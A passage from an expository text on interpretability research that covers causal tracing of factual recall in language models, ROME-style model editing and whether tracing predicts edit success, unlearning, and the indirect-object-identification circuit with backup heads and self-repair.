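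The test can understate attention's contribution. An MLP reads only its own position, so restoring the state there gives it clean input. Attention at the same position also reads the earlier tokens of the name, which are still noised. Its output would be partly corrupted even without freezing, so freezing it changes less. The experiment is good evidence that the MLPs matter, but it could miss attention's role in combining the tokens of a multi-token name.

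### The storage hypothesis

From these results, Meng and colleagues hypothesized that middle-layer MLPs store factual associations and recall them at the subject's last token. Under this hypothesis, the MLPs take in a vector that identifies the subject and add properties of the subject to the residual stream. These additions build up over several layers, and attention in the upper layers then copies the result to the end of the prompt. Meng and colleagues also conjectured that any one of the middle MLPs could store a given fact equally well.

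The activation experiments support the claim about processing better than the claim about storage. A layer's output can matter because its weights contain the fact, or because the layer converts information from elsewhere into a usable form. Meng and colleagues then tested the hypothesis by editing the weights of one MLP layer, but whether tracing identifies good places to edit is a separate question.

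They found a similar early site in GPT-2 Medium, GPT-2 Large, GPT-J and the 20-billion-parameter GPT-NeoX. In GPT-J and GPT-NeoX, attention in the first few layers also had a noticeable effect at the subject's last token. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022) reports the same for GPT-J and suggests that this attention recognises the words of a name as a unit. As before, freezing this attention made little difference, which the paper takes as evidence that attention is not an important mediator. The noised tokens earlier in the name weaken that inference here too.

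### What the noise does

The baseline in causal tracing is an input that no text could produce, whereas the gender study used a sentence about a nurse. The noise has nine times the variance of the model's embeddings, so a noised embedding has ten times the variance of a real one and typically lies about three times as far from the average embedding (√10 is about 3.2). The model was never trained on such vectors.

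Using noise instead of swapping the subject changes what the total effect compares. If a researcher replaces the Eiffel Tower with the Colosseum, both prompts are about a famous building in a European capital, so the contrast isolates whatever distinguishes Paris from Rome. Noise removes all of this information, including the fact that the subject is a building. Restoring a component that only encodes "famous European building" could therefore raise the probability of "Paris" in a noised run, because it narrows down the possible answers. It would have almost no effect in a swapped run, because the component has nearly the same value for both subjects.

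The amount of noise also matters. Meng and colleagues found that noise with the same standard deviation as the embeddings produced a total effect too small to trace, and that uniform noise had smaller effects than Gaussian noise. The early site still appeared with uniform noise, with noise matched to the mean and covariance of real embeddings, and when they also corrupted the token after the subject. These checks show that the location doesn't depend on one type of noise, but they all compare a real subject with a meaningless one.

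*Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) replaces the random noise with an optimised way of removing the subject and reports that this locates the relevant components more precisely. The method avoids some of the arbitrary damage caused by noise, but it still compares the model's behaviour with and without the subject.

### Swapping the subject instead

Zhang and Nanda (2023) compared corrupting prompts with noise to replacing them with other real prompts in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*. They collected 145 pairs of factual prompts with equal lengths but different answers, such as "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Colosseum is in". Each prompt in a pair served once as the clean prompt and once as the corrupted one. They restored MLP outputs at the subject's last token in GPT-2 XL, five adjacent layers at a time.

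When Zhang and Nanda corrupted the subject with noise, the effects had a clear peak around layer 16, close to the one Meng and colleagues had found. When they swapped in a different subject, the peak was barely visible. This held whether they measured the outcome by probability or by logit difference, and the noise peak was two to five times as high for all the window sizes they tried. The choice of corruption therefore changed the height of the peak without moving it to another part of the network.

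Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise disrupts the model's normal mechanisms. Their evidence is from a different task, where GPT-2 small completes "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to" with "Mary". Certain late attention heads copy the name they attend to, and on ordinary sentences they give "Mary" an average attention weight of 0.58. Replacing the second "John" with "Mary" makes "John" the correct answer, and the heads then favor "John" in the same way. Adding noise to the second "John" instead makes them divide their attention between the two names, with weights of 0.26 and 0.21. Restoring the earlier heads that influence where these heads attend recovers the full logit difference between the names after a swap, but only about half of it after noise.

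This shows that noise can disturb a mechanism as well as remove the information in question. But it doesn't explain the factual recall result, because the disturbance made restoration less successful in the names task, whereas noise made restoration look more successful in factual recall.

Two other explanations fit the factual result better. First, middle MLPs may supply general information about the subject. Restoring that information helps when the subject has been noised, but makes little difference when it has been swapped for a similar subject that shares the information. Second, a swapped prompt supports a different answer. When researchers restore some MLPs to their values for the Eiffel Tower, the rest of the network is still processing the Colosseum and favours "Rome", whereas a noised prompt doesn't consistently favour another answer. The noise result still holds under both explanations,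 but it is weaker evidence that the MLPs retrieve one particular fact.

Which method gives sharper peaks depends on the task. When Zhang and Nanda repeated the comparison on addition and subtraction in GPT-J, swapping the numbers gave peaks up to four times as sharp as adding noise did. For multiplication, the two methods gave nearly the same results. They recommend swapping wherever a suitable substitute exists, because both prompts then resemble the text the model was trained on.

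### Probability or logits

The same study shows that the choice of outcome measure affects which token looks important. Zhang and Nanda restored MLPs at every position and added up the effects over all layers. The table gives the sum for the subject's last token divided by the sum for its middle tokens.

| Corruption | Measured by probability | Measured by logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| Swapped subject | 4.33 | 1.22 |
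| Noise | 1.74 | 0.77 |

The last token has by far the largest effect on probability, the metric Meng and colleagues used. On logit difference, its effect is only slightly larger than that of the middle tokens when subjects are swapped, and the middle tokens have the larger total effect when noise is added.

Part of the reason is probably the shape of the softmax function. Suppose only two answers are possible and the corrupted run has a logit difference of −4, which gives the correct answer a probability of 1.8%. A patch that raises the difference by 1 adds about 3 percentage points, while one that raises it by 3 adds about 25. The second patch's effect is three times as large in logits but more than eight times as large in probability. When the starting probability is low, measuring by probability therefore exaggerates the gap between the strongest site and the others, which makes a map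 of the effects look more concentrated.

Measuring by probability also makes it hard to detect components that work against the correct answer. If the corrupted run gives that answer a probability of 3%, patching a component can't lower it by more than 3 percentage points, however strongly the component works against the answer. In the task with John and Mary, Zhang and Nanda detected one such attention head using logit difference but not using probability. They generally advise against using probability for this reason.

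Logit difference is harder to use with noise, because noise makes the subject meaningless and leaves no obvious wrong answer whose logit can be subtracted. Zhang and Nanda used the wrong answer from the swapped prompt, which made the comparison fair. But someone tracing with noise alone would have to choose a wrong answer, and the choice can change the result.

They also re-examined the measure that Stolfo and colleagues used for arithmetic, which divides each change by a probability. It gave an extremely sharp peak with swapped numbers, mostly because the correct answer's probability in the corrupted run was tiny, and dividing by it magnified the differences between layers.

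### One layer or several

Meng and colleagues needed windows of ten layers to see the separate effects of MLPs and attention. A window centred on layer 17 covers layers 13 to 22, more than a fifth of GPT-2 XL, so the result cannot identify a single layer.

Zhang and Nanda restored each MLP on its own and found only a weak peak, at layer 15. They then compared the effect of restoring neighbouring layers together with the sum of their individual effects. When they used noise as the corruption and probability as the metric, the joint effect at the peak was 1.40 times the sum for windows of three layers, 1.75 times for five and 1.59 times for ten.

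The joint effect is also a pure indirect effect, with the whole window as its mediator. Zhang and Nanda suggest two reasons it can exceed the sum. The layers may carry out a computation together that none can complete alone, or restoring a whole window may stop corrupted information from re-entering between the restored layers. When the effect is measured in probability, the curve of the softmax function probably adds to the gap, because two logit gains together raise the probability of a still-unlikely answer by more than the sum of their separate effects. The softmax curve isn't the whole explanation, because the joint effect was typically at least 20% larger than the sum across their combinations of window, corruption and measure.

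They advise trying single layers first and using windows only if the separate effects are too small to see. In GPT-2 XL, the results support a less precise conclusion than the original maps suggest. Many middle MLPs together can restore a fact, but none has a much larger effect than the others.

### The same site in newer models

Researchers have kept using noise despite this advice, and much of the evidence from newer models depends on it. Park and Jo (2026), in *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, traced facts in two ordinary models that predict text from left to right, LLaMA-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, and in two *masked diffusion* models, LLaDA-8B and Dream-7B, which start from a row of blanks and fill them in over several steps. In all four, the main early site was the MLPs in the early to middle layers, at the subject's last token.

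In the diffusion models, the effects still peak at the subject's last token, even though every position can attend to the entire prompt. The peak therefore can't be explained by the last token being the first position that can attend to the whole name, which is true only in left-to-right models. Dream may have inherited the pattern from Qwen2.5, which its developers started from, but LLaDA's developers trained their model from scratch.

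The effect was weaker in the diffusion models, LLaDA and Dream. Park and Jo divided each indirect effect by the total effect for the same fact, so 100% means full recovery. Among the facts each model was most confident about, restoring the best window recovered 86% in LLaMA and 77% in Qwen, but only 31% in LLaDA and 53% in Dream. The gap remained when they compared facts that the paired models predicted with similar confidence. They conclude that recall is more spread out in diffusion models. Like Meng and colleagues, they restored ten layers at a time, which is about a third of these networks, so "early to middle" gives only a rough location.

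Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, dispute that MLPs are always the main site of factual recall. They traced 100 facts in each of 17 models. MLPs were the main site in GPT-2 XL and LLaMA-3.2-1B, but in Qwen-2.5-1.5B and a DeepSeek model built on Qwen, restoring the earliest attention layers had a large effect.

When they froze components instead, the results suggested the opposite. For each model, they chose the layer where the restoration effects were most concentrated and held that layer's output at the corrupted value.

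| Model | Fall in the indirect effect, attention frozen | Fall in the indirect effect, MLP frozen |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 31% | 70% |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 11% | 89% |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 8% | 84% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 0% | 84% |

Choe and colleagues conclude that freezing fails to suppress attention because information can take other routes. In a third test, they instead set the attention or MLP outputs of five consecutive layers to zero at the subject's last token, then counted how many of the model's top 50 predictions were related to the subject. Removing early attention greatly reduced this count in the Qwen-based models, and they infer that these models store many of their facts in attention.

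The results can be reconciled without that inference. Restoring an attention layer's output brings back clean information that the layer gathered from the earlier tokens of the name. Freezing the same layer in a run where those tokens are still noised removes little, because there was little clean information to gather. Setting the layer's output to zero in an ordinary run prevents the model from combining "Space" and "Needle", so it can't retrieve the tower's location, wherever it stores that fact. Early attention may therefore be necessary for recall in Qwen without containing the facts. Park and Jo's results fit this reading, since they also found an early contribution from attention in Qwen but a larger one from the MLPs.

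### How many layers a fact needs

Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, replaced the subject of each prompt with another real subject instead of adding noise. For example, they replaced Angela Merkel with Bill Gates in "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is". They tested 2,000 facts in each of two models, LLaMA 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B.

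They first looked for the layer after which the subject needs no further processing. They took the vectors at the subject's tokens after a given layer and supplied those same vectors to every later layer. On average, the model could still answer correctly from layer 4.6 of 32 in LLaMA and from layer 8.0 of 36 in Qwen.

They then searched for a minimal set of earlier layers. The representation of Merkel passed only through the chosen layers, while the skipped layers received values from the prompt about Gates. If the model still answered "German", it didn't need the skipped layers. For most facts, no single layer was enough, and the average set had 5.9 layers in LLaMA and 8.0 in Qwen, counting the embedding as a layer.

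Hochman and colleagues also emphasise that the sets have gaps. The evidence is strong for Qwen, where 79% of the sets skipped at least one layer. In LLaMA only 33% did, so most facts there used an unbroken run of early layers.

When Hochman and colleagues let the search continue into later layers, they found a different working set for about 80% of the facts in LLaMA and 83% in Qwen. These alternatives were longer and ended much deeper, around layer 14 in LLaMA and layer 18 in Qwen. Their depth depended on the intervention, and the alternatives in LLaMA ended around layer 18 when the skipped layers received an earlier version of Merkel's representation instead of values for Gates. The researchers acknowledge that the model may never use these alternatives without intervention.

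Their evidence counts against reading a tracing peak as the place where a fact is stored, and it agrees with the weak single-layer effects that Zhang and Nanda found. It is weaker evidence against the original hypothesis, which already held that information builds up over several MLPs. The alternative routes also show why restoring a state and removing it can give such different results. A set of layers can be enough to produce a fact even though the model has another way to produce it.

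Many recent models complicate causal tracing further because they are *mixture-of-experts* models. Each layer has many separate MLPs, called experts, and sends each token to only a few of them. In *Expert-Aware Causal Tracing of Factual Recall in Sparse MoE Language Models*, Lu, Modarressi and colleagues (2026) asked whether a layer's effect comes from one expert. They used noise but measured the logit difference between the true answer and a false one. For each model they chose a layer and an expert using 128 facts, then tested the choice on another 128.

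In Qwen3-30B-A3B, which uses 8 of 128 experts per layer for each token, restoring the combined output of the experts in layer 44 raised the logit difference by 0.90. One expert accounted for 0.46 of this, well above the average for the other active experts. Substituting the same expert's output from a different fact had almost no effect (−0.03), so its contribution was specific to the original fact. In Mixtral, which uses two of eight experts, restoring the whole layer recovered 0.46, but restoring the chosen expert recovered only 0.10, less than the average for the other active experts, so the effect came from the two experts together.

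Lu and colleagues restored outputs only at the last token of the prompt, where the model makes its prediction. Their results therefore apply only to the late site and don't show which experts process the subject's name. Even at the late site, the restored expert never made the true answer Qwen's top prediction.

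## A test of causal tracing: do the located layers predict where editing works?

If the middle MLPs store facts, as Meng and colleagues inferred from tracing, changing the weights of one of these MLPs should change a fact. To test this, they built the editing method *Rank-One Model Editing* (ROME). Many later editing methods also use tracing to choose their layers, which makes sense only if a layer's tracing effect predicts how well editing that layer will work.

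### How ROME rewrites a fact

ROME edits the MLP in a single layer, changing only the second of its two matrices, W. Meng and colleagues treat W as a memory that turns a *key* k (the values of the MLP's neurons) into a *value* v (the MLP's output), so that Wk = v. To make GPT-2 XL output that the Space Needle is in Paris, they would take three steps.

1. They run the model on short random texts followed by "Space Needle" and average the neurons' values at the last token. This average is the key, k′.
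2. They search for an output vector, v′, that makes the model answer "Paris" when it replaces the MLP's output at that token. A penalty discourages changes to how the model completes "Space Needle is a", so that the model still treats the subject as a tower.
3. They change the matrix so that k′ produces v′:

new W = W + Λ(C⁻¹k′)ᵀ, where Λ = (v′ − Wk′) / ((C⁻¹k′)ᵀk′)

C describes how keys vary across a sample of Wikipedia text. Multiplying the new matrix by k′ gives exactly v′. For any other key k, the output shifts by Λ times (C⁻¹k′)ᵀk, which is small if k has little in common with k′.

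After a good edit, the model gives the new answer to the original prompt and its paraphrases, but keeps the old answer for *neighbours*, which are similar subjects with the same old answer, such as other landmarks in Seattle. Meng and colleagues tested this with CounterFact, a collection of 21,919 false statements. After ROME edits to GPT-2 XL, the new answer was more likely than the old one for 100% of the edited prompts and 96.4% of the paraphrases. For neighbours, the old answer was still more likely in 75.4% of cases, compared with 78.1% before editing. Ordinary fine-tuning of one layer scored 100%, 87.9% and 40.4% on the same three measures.

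Meng and colleagues also tried ROME at different layers and tokens. Edits worked best at the subject's last token and generalised best at layer 18, close to the tracing peak. They took this agreement as confirmation that they had found where the model stores facts. But they compared averages across facts, and both averages could peak in the middle layers even if tracing a particular fact didn't help predict the best layer for editing it. The editing peak also doesn't fit well with their conjecture that any middle MLP could store any fact, which implies that edits should work about equally well throughout the middle layers.

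### Tracing against editing, fact by fact

*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) made the comparison for individual facts. The researchers took 652 facts that GPT-J completes correctly and used ROME to replace the true object with a false one, applying the edit separately at nine of the model's 28 layers. Their main measure was the *rewrite score*, the rise in the new object's probability as a share of the largest possible rise. For example, a rise from 1% to 90.1% scores 0.9.

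They measured the tracing effect at a layer by restoring the MLP outputs of five neighbouring layers and calculating how much of the true object's lost probability came back, using the token with the largest effect. If tracing finds the weights worth editing, edits at layer 6 should work better for facts with a large tracing effect there. The correlation between tracing effect and editing success at layer 6 was −0.13, and at most other layers it was close to zero. Many facts had their strongest effects outside layers 4 to 9, the range that ROME and its successor MEMIT edit, yet edits at layer 6 had an average score of 99%.

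Hase and colleagues also found that the choice of layer alone explains 94.7% of the variance in rewrite scores, the tracing effect alone explains 1.6%, and the two together explain 94.8%.

The 94.7% is less informative than it looks, because it probably reflects low scores in a single layer. Average rewrite scores were above 96% in every layer except the last, and the overall spread of scores is about what one layer with scores near 0 and eight with scores near 1 would produce. Almost every edit in the other layers succeeded, so there was little variation there for tracing to predict.

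Paraphrases give a better test, because the choice of layer explains only 27.9% of the variance in their scores. Adding the tracing effect raises this to 30.3%. The average of the rewrite, paraphrase and neighbour scores was somewhat negatively related to the tracing effect at most layers. The conclusion that tracing is a poor guide to where editing works therefore doesn't depend on the most striking figure.

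The result also held in GPT-2 XL, on a second dataset, with windows of ten layers, and for the 74 facts whose tracing effects were largest in just a few layers. Hase and colleagues also measured a layer's importance by setting its MLP outputs to zero in an ordinary run. That measure didn't predict editing success either, so the problem isn't specific to restoring clean values in a noised run.

### Making the edit more like the trace

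Because tracing restores a true answer while ROME inserts a false one, Hase and colleagues tried four other editing tasks, some of them closer to tracing. They used ROME, MEMIT (which spreads its change over several layers), and fine-tuning of either one layer or five. The last column shows the largest amount of variance, among the four methods, that tracing explained beyond the choice of layer.

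| Task | Prompt | Aim of the edit | Variance added by tracing (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error injection (the original task) | Ordinary | Make a false object more likely | 0.2 |
| Tracing reversal | Ordinary | Make the noised prompt's answer more likely | 1.5 |
| Fact erasure | Ordinary | Make the true object less likely | 0.3 |
| Fact amplification | Ordinary | Make the true object more likely | 1.1 |
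| Fact forcing | Noised subject | Make the true object more likely | 3.2 |

Fact forcing has little practical use, but it has the same input and target as tracing. With fine-tuning, the tracing effect on its own explains about 10% of the variance in editing success on this task, though the choice of layer already explains most of that. Fact amplification has the same target but an ordinary prompt, so Hase and colleagues attribute the stronger link in fact forcing to its noised input. Even for fact forcing, they found it better to ignore the tracing results and always edit an early-to-middle layer.

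### Restoring a value and choosing a new one

One explanation is that tracing misidentifies where facts are stored. In *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026), which presents a tool for tracing and editing, the Eiffel Tower's location traced to layer 16, 12 or 20 depending on the wording of the prompt. This gives the explanation some support, because a stored fact shouldn't move when the question changes. But these are only a few examples, and if neighbouring layers have similar effects, small differences can decide which layer has the largest effect.

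Hase and colleagues instead prefer the explanation that tracing and editing measure different things. Tracing shows where activations carry information about a fact, which may not be the best place to change the model's output.

In the notation of mediation analysis, causal tracing measures Y(0, M(1)) − Y(0, M(0)), where M(1) is the output that a layer produces for the clean prompt. ROME instead relies on Y(1, v′), where v′ is an output optimised to produce the new answer. If a layer's output were the same with and without the subject's name, its indirect effect would be zero, but a different output could still make the model predict "Paris". Similarly, a drug might not change a patient's aspirin intake, even though a large enough dose of aspirin would change the patient's recovery.

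A patch also affects only one run, whereas a change to W affects every later prompt. Whether an edit carries over to paraphrases and leaves neighbours unchanged depends on how similar their keys are to k′, which tracing doesn't measure. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, likewise argue that such interventions support claims about their effects on the tested prompts but not claims about a unique location.

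Each layer adds its output to the residual stream, so a large enough addition at one layer could outweigh what several others contribute. This helps explain why an edit can work at a layer that doesn't hold the fact. Hase and colleagues suggest that many layers could store a given fact and that some happen to do so. Meng and colleagues similarly conjecture that the middle MLPs are interchangeable. If this is right, a successful edit shows that a layer can hold a fact, but not that it held the fact before the edit.

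Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, found a similar problem with steering. They tried to make the answers of Alpaca, a 7-billion-parameter model, more truthful. Following an earlier study, they used probing to select 16 of its 1,024 attention heads. Adding a simple vector to the selected heads improved the answers much more than doing the same to random heads.

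Wang and Veitch then optimised the intervention for each set of heads. With this change, random heads often worked as well as the selected ones, and both sets came close to matching optimisation across the whole model. Of 24 single heads chosen at random, five were just as effective, and none of the five had high probing accuracy. Because the selected heads were chosen by probing, this result doesn't test mediation scores. But it shows that a strong optimiser can make almost any location look important. ROME also optimises the value it inserts.

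*COMPASS* (2026) reports a more favourable result for causal selection. The method finds attention heads that carry a signal for whether an answer is correct, then steers only the heads where intervening changes the answer. Only a few heads pass this test. The selection works partly because it tests heads with nearly the same intervention used later for steering, whereas causal tracing and ROME use quite different interventions.

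### Choosing layers in newer models

Studies from 2026 generally find that testing edits directly is better than tracing for choosing which layer to edit. In *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them*, Datta, Liu and Chhabra (2026) used a variant of ROME to edit facts in GPT-2 XL, LLaMA2-7B and Gemma3-12B. For each dataset, they compared the best layer for each fact with the single layer that worked best on average.

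The single layer was usually almost as good. The largest gaps were on WikiBio, a dataset of biographical facts. For this dataset, the paper also reports the accuracy of edits at layers chosen by causal mediation analysis.

| Choice of layer, WikiBio | GPT-2 XL | Gemma3-12B |
|---|---|---|
| Best layer for each fact | 89.0% | 93.0% |
| Best single layer | 82.6% | 85.4% |
| Layer chosen by mediation analysis | 68.9% | 68.2% |

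The first two rows have an advantage because Datta and colleagues chose those layers using the test facts. But they found that a good layer for one dataset usually works well on others, so a researcher can choose a layer in advance. The best layer still varies between individual facts, so a method that predicts it for each fact could be useful.

Park and Jo reached a similar conclusion with MEMIT in masked diffusion models. The best layers for editing overlapped with those that tracing had found but didn't match them exactly, so they chose layers by measuring how well edits worked. Tracing did identify the best token for editing, which was the subject's last. Edits worked almost as well at the subject's first token and much worse after the subject. Hase and colleagues also accept that tracing helped to identify the right token, although they note that nobody had tested this for individual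 facts.

*Towards Localized and Disentangled Knowledge Editing for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) found that, in a model that handles both images and text, editing layers chosen by tracing worked slightly better than simply editing the last three layers. Tracing improved each of the three standard scores by less than half a point. It also raised a finer-grained score for generalisation from 70.9 to 75.0, but the corresponding score for avoiding side effects fell from 19.8 to 17.4.

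Some researchers still rely on tracing. *Moir* (2026), another editing method, chooses the block of neighbouring layers with the largest sum of indirect effects. In Qwen3, one of its models, the tracing peak moved from layer 8 to layer 14 after instruction tuning.

### The case for better localisation

Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanistic Unlearning*, defend localisation but not causal tracing. They argue that scoring components by their effect on the output tends to find those that extract a fact and format it as an answer. Editing these components can change one kind of answer but leave the knowledge in place. They recommend editing the MLPs that look up the fact and add it to the subject's representation.

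They compared the two approaches in Gemma-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B. In one task, they fine-tuned only the selected components to change which sport the model associates with each of 16 or 64 athletes. To find the lookup layers, they trained probes to predict the sport and noted where accuracy rose sharply. For CounterFact, they identified the components that write the answer directly to the logits, then the MLPs with the largest effects through those components. This second procedure measures path-specific effects, so it is a more detailed form of mediation analysis.

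Most methods can produce the new answer on the edited prompts themselves, so Guo and colleagues used harder tests. When they asked about the athletes in a multiple-choice format, models edited at the lookup layers gave the new sport over 40 percentage points more often than models edited at other locations. They also retrained the edited models on the true sports of half the athletes and tested them on the other half. The retraining recovered up to 63% of the supposedly forgotten facts after edits guided by causal tracing, but only about 20% after edits to the lookup layers.

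Localisation can therefore affect how thorough an edit is, even when it hardly affects success on the original prompt. The evidence against tracing is weaker, because Guo and colleagues ranked components by their scores, whereas Meng and colleagues deliberately chose the early site over the late one. Part of the difference may come from editing late components that Meng and colleagues would have avoided. The retraining test also distinguished the methods only on the task with individual athletes, since retraining on CounterFact recovered almost nothing for any method.

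Studies of *unlearning*, which aims to remove information from a model, disagree about whether it helps to locate that information first. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025) found in *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?* that effective unlearning does not require changing one particular set of parameters. But researchers rarely know where a model stores the information, so a poor result at a chosen location could mean that location doesn't matter or that they chose the wrong one.

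Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026), in *LACUNA*, avoided this problem by planting information in known places. They trained models with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters on personal details of invented people, divided into groups, and let the data for each group change only its own random 5% of the eligible weights. They then tested whether unlearning methods changed the right weights, using a score where 1 is perfect and 0.5 means that a method doesn't distinguish the planted weights from the others.

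For email addresses in the smaller model, the best existing method scored 0.515, while a simple method given the true locations scored 0.915. The simple method also removed the addresses effectively, and fewer of them resurfaced when Boglioni and colleagues attacked the model by training it further on other people's details. For phone and driver's licence numbers, however, the best existing method resisted this attack equally well without finding the right weights.

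These results show that accurate localisation can help, but not that causal tracing provides it. Boglioni and colleagues did not run causal tracing themselves, and one of the methods they tested, AlphaEdit, edits early and middle layers that earlier work had recommended. They also scattered the planted weights at random across the layers, so no method could have found them by choosing layers alone.

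Unlearning depends on how much a model's representations of different knowledge overlap, as well as on where the knowledge is located. *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (2026) keeps the data and the unlearning algorithms fixed and varies only the model. Under all three algorithms, models with less overlap could forget the target information with less damage to other knowledge. A tracing score for one fact doesn't measure this overlap, because it measures only the effect on that fact's answer.

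## A name-copying circuit: backup heads and hidden interaction

Most of the studies so far patched one component or block of layers at a time. In 2022, researchers at Redwood Research and the University of California, Berkeley, instead tried to explain a whole behaviour of GPT-2 small, head by head. They found heads that contribute little until other heads stop working. Later studies of this example showed how much the result of a patch can depend on the rest of the network.

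### Mary, John and John

GPT-2 small completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". This task is called *indirect object identification*, because Mary is the indirect object of "gave". Zhang and Nanda used the same task to compare noise with swapped prompts. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) uses sentences built from 15 templates filled with random names, places and objects. The outcome is the logit of the correct name (here "Mary") minus the logit of the other name ("John"). It averages 3.56, and the correct name has the higher logit 99.3% of the time.

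The original sentence is the treatment (1). The baseline (0) is an "ABC" sentence, which uses the same template with three unrelated names, such as "When Alice and Bob went to the store, Carol gave a drink to". No name is repeated, so nothing in the sentence indicates which name is the answer.

Wang and colleagues switched a head off by *mean ablation*, replacing its output with its average over ABC sentences from the same template. This removes information about particular names but keeps what is constant, such as the grammar. They also tried setting outputs to zero, but this gave noisy results, perhaps because later components rely on the average value.

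### Tracing one route at a time

Ordinary patching changes the input to everything after the patched head, so it can't show whether the head affects the output directly or through later heads. Wang and colleagues therefore introduced *path patching*, which measures the effect of one head (the sender) on a chosen receiver, such as the logits or the input of a later head.

1. They run the model on the original sentence and on the ABC sentence, and store the output of every head.
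2. They run the original sentence again, giving the sender its ABC output and holding all other heads at their original outputs. The MLPs recompute as usual. They record what the receiver would get as input.
3. They run the original sentence a last time with the recorded input in the receiver, and let everything after the receiver respond.

The result is a path-specific effect. A "direct" route here may still pass through MLPs, but not through other heads.

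Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the logits. Replacing the direct contribution of three late heads sharply lowered the logit difference, while replacing that of two others raised it. They then looked for the heads that influence where the first three attend, and kept tracing backwards in the same way. The circuit they found has 26 heads.

| Group | Heads | Main position | Role |
|---|---|---|---|
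| Previous token heads | 2 | The word after the first "John" | Record that the word before was "John" |
| Duplicate token heads | 3 | The second "John" | Attend to the first "John" and mark the name as repeated |
| Induction heads | 4 | The second "John" | Mark the repetition by another route, using the previous token heads' output |
| S-inhibition heads | 4 | The last word | Steer the name movers away from "John" |
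| Name movers | 3 | The last word | Attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output |
| Negative name movers | 2 | The last word | Attend to names and lower their logits |
| Backup name movers | 8 | The last word | Copy the name when the name movers are missing |

The evidence for these roles varies, but it is strong for the name movers. These heads attend mostly to "Mary". When Wang and colleagues computed what each would write if it attended fully to a given name, that name was among the top five predictions more than 95% of the time, compared with under 20% for an average head. Wang and colleagues did not complete all the checks they wanted on the duplicate token and induction heads. They also left the MLPs almost unexamined, although the model can't do the task without the MLPs after the first layer.

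The S-inhibition heads carry two signals, one for the repeated name and one for its position. Wang and colleagues separated them by patching these heads with activations from altered sentences. Reversing the name signal lowered the logit difference from 3.55 to 1.77, reversing the position signal lowered it to −0.99, and reversing both lowered it to −3.16. Reversing the name signal therefore lowers the logit difference by 1.78 when the position signal is intact and by 2.17 when it is reversed, so the two signals interact only a little.

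The researchers also used the circuit to predict a weakness. If the model finds the answer by discarding a repeated name, repeating "Mary" should cause errors. When they added a sentence such as "Mary had a good day", the model ranked the wrong name higher 23.4% of the time, compared with 0.4% when the added sentence was about John. They concede that someone could have thought of this test without knowing the circuit.

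### Heads that take over

When Wang and colleagues removed all three name movers at once, the logit difference fell by only 5%. They repeated the path patching in the damaged model and found that other heads were now writing "Mary" to the output. They selected the eight with the largest effects, using a threshold of 2% that they call arbitrary, and named them backup name movers. Only four behave much like the originals. Two copy both names equally, and two attend mainly to "John".

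The two negative heads, as well as the backups, kept the drop small. One pushed less strongly against "Mary", and the other, L10H7 (head 7 in layer 10, with layers and heads numbered from zero), began to push towards it.

This makes it hard to tell when a circuit is complete. With every head outside the circuit switched off, the 26 heads kept 87% of the full model's logit difference, falling short by 0.46. A smaller circuit of 13 heads, with no backup or negative heads, fell short by only 0.1. The smaller circuit therefore scores better on this measure, called *faithfulness*, even though it leaves out half of the heads.

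Wang and colleagues therefore also tested *completeness*. They removed the same heads from the circuit and from the full model, and checked whether the two still behaved alike. They did for random selections of heads and for whole groups. But a search for the worst cases found selections where the two differed by up to 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference, so the circuit leaves out something the model can use. The heads in those selections came from several groups and had no obvious common role.

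In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) repeated the removal with a different set of prompts. Removing the three name movers lowered the logit difference by 0.28, from a starting value of 2.57. When they also removed the backups, the damage was 1.9 times the sum of the heads' individual effects.

### Two rocks and one bottle

Philosophers of causation have long discussed cases like this. Suzy and Billy each throw a rock at a bottle, and either rock alone would break it. If either of them hadn't thrown, the other's rock would still have broken the bottle, so a test that removes one throw at a time would show no effect for either.

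*Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) applies two versions of the story to neural networks. In *overdetermination*, both rocks hit the bottle at the same time. In *preemption*, Suzy's rock breaks the bottle before Billy's arrives, but Billy's would have broken it a moment later. Backup heads are a case of preemption because they stay mostly inactive while the name movers work.

Mueller argues that removing single components would reveal the main cause but not the backup. In the strict version of the story, removing either one would reveal nothing, since the bottle breaks without Suzy too. In practice, main components are often detectable because the backups compensate only partly. Mueller knew of no confirmed example of simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model in 2024. When several components promote the same answer, their effects usually add, so removing any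 one of them still makes some difference.

### How common is self-repair?

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found compensation in a much larger model, a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepMind's Chinchilla. They ran it on 1,209 factual prompts and replaced the output of one layer at a time with that layer's output from other prompts.

McGrath and colleagues compared two measures of a layer's effect on the logit of the model's top prediction. The first was the layer's own contribution, with all later layers held fixed. The second, which is what noising measures, was how far the logit fell when the layer was damaged and later layers could respond. They expected the second to be at least as large as the first, because damage to one layer should also disrupt those that depend on it. For most prompts and layers, the second was smaller.

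In one example, they replaced the output of attention layer 18, and attention layer 20 increased its own contribution. They named this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grew new heads. Late MLPs also compensated. They normally lower the logit of the leading prediction, but they lowered it less when the layer promoting that prediction was missing. In the middle layers, where compensation was strongest, the two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit, so a layer that contributes 1 to the logit would seem to contribute only about 0.3.

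Wang and colleagues guessed that backup heads come from dropout in training. McGrath and colleagues found backup behavior in a model trained without dropout, so dropout can't be the only cause. They conjecture that training itself may occasionally break components and so reward robustness.

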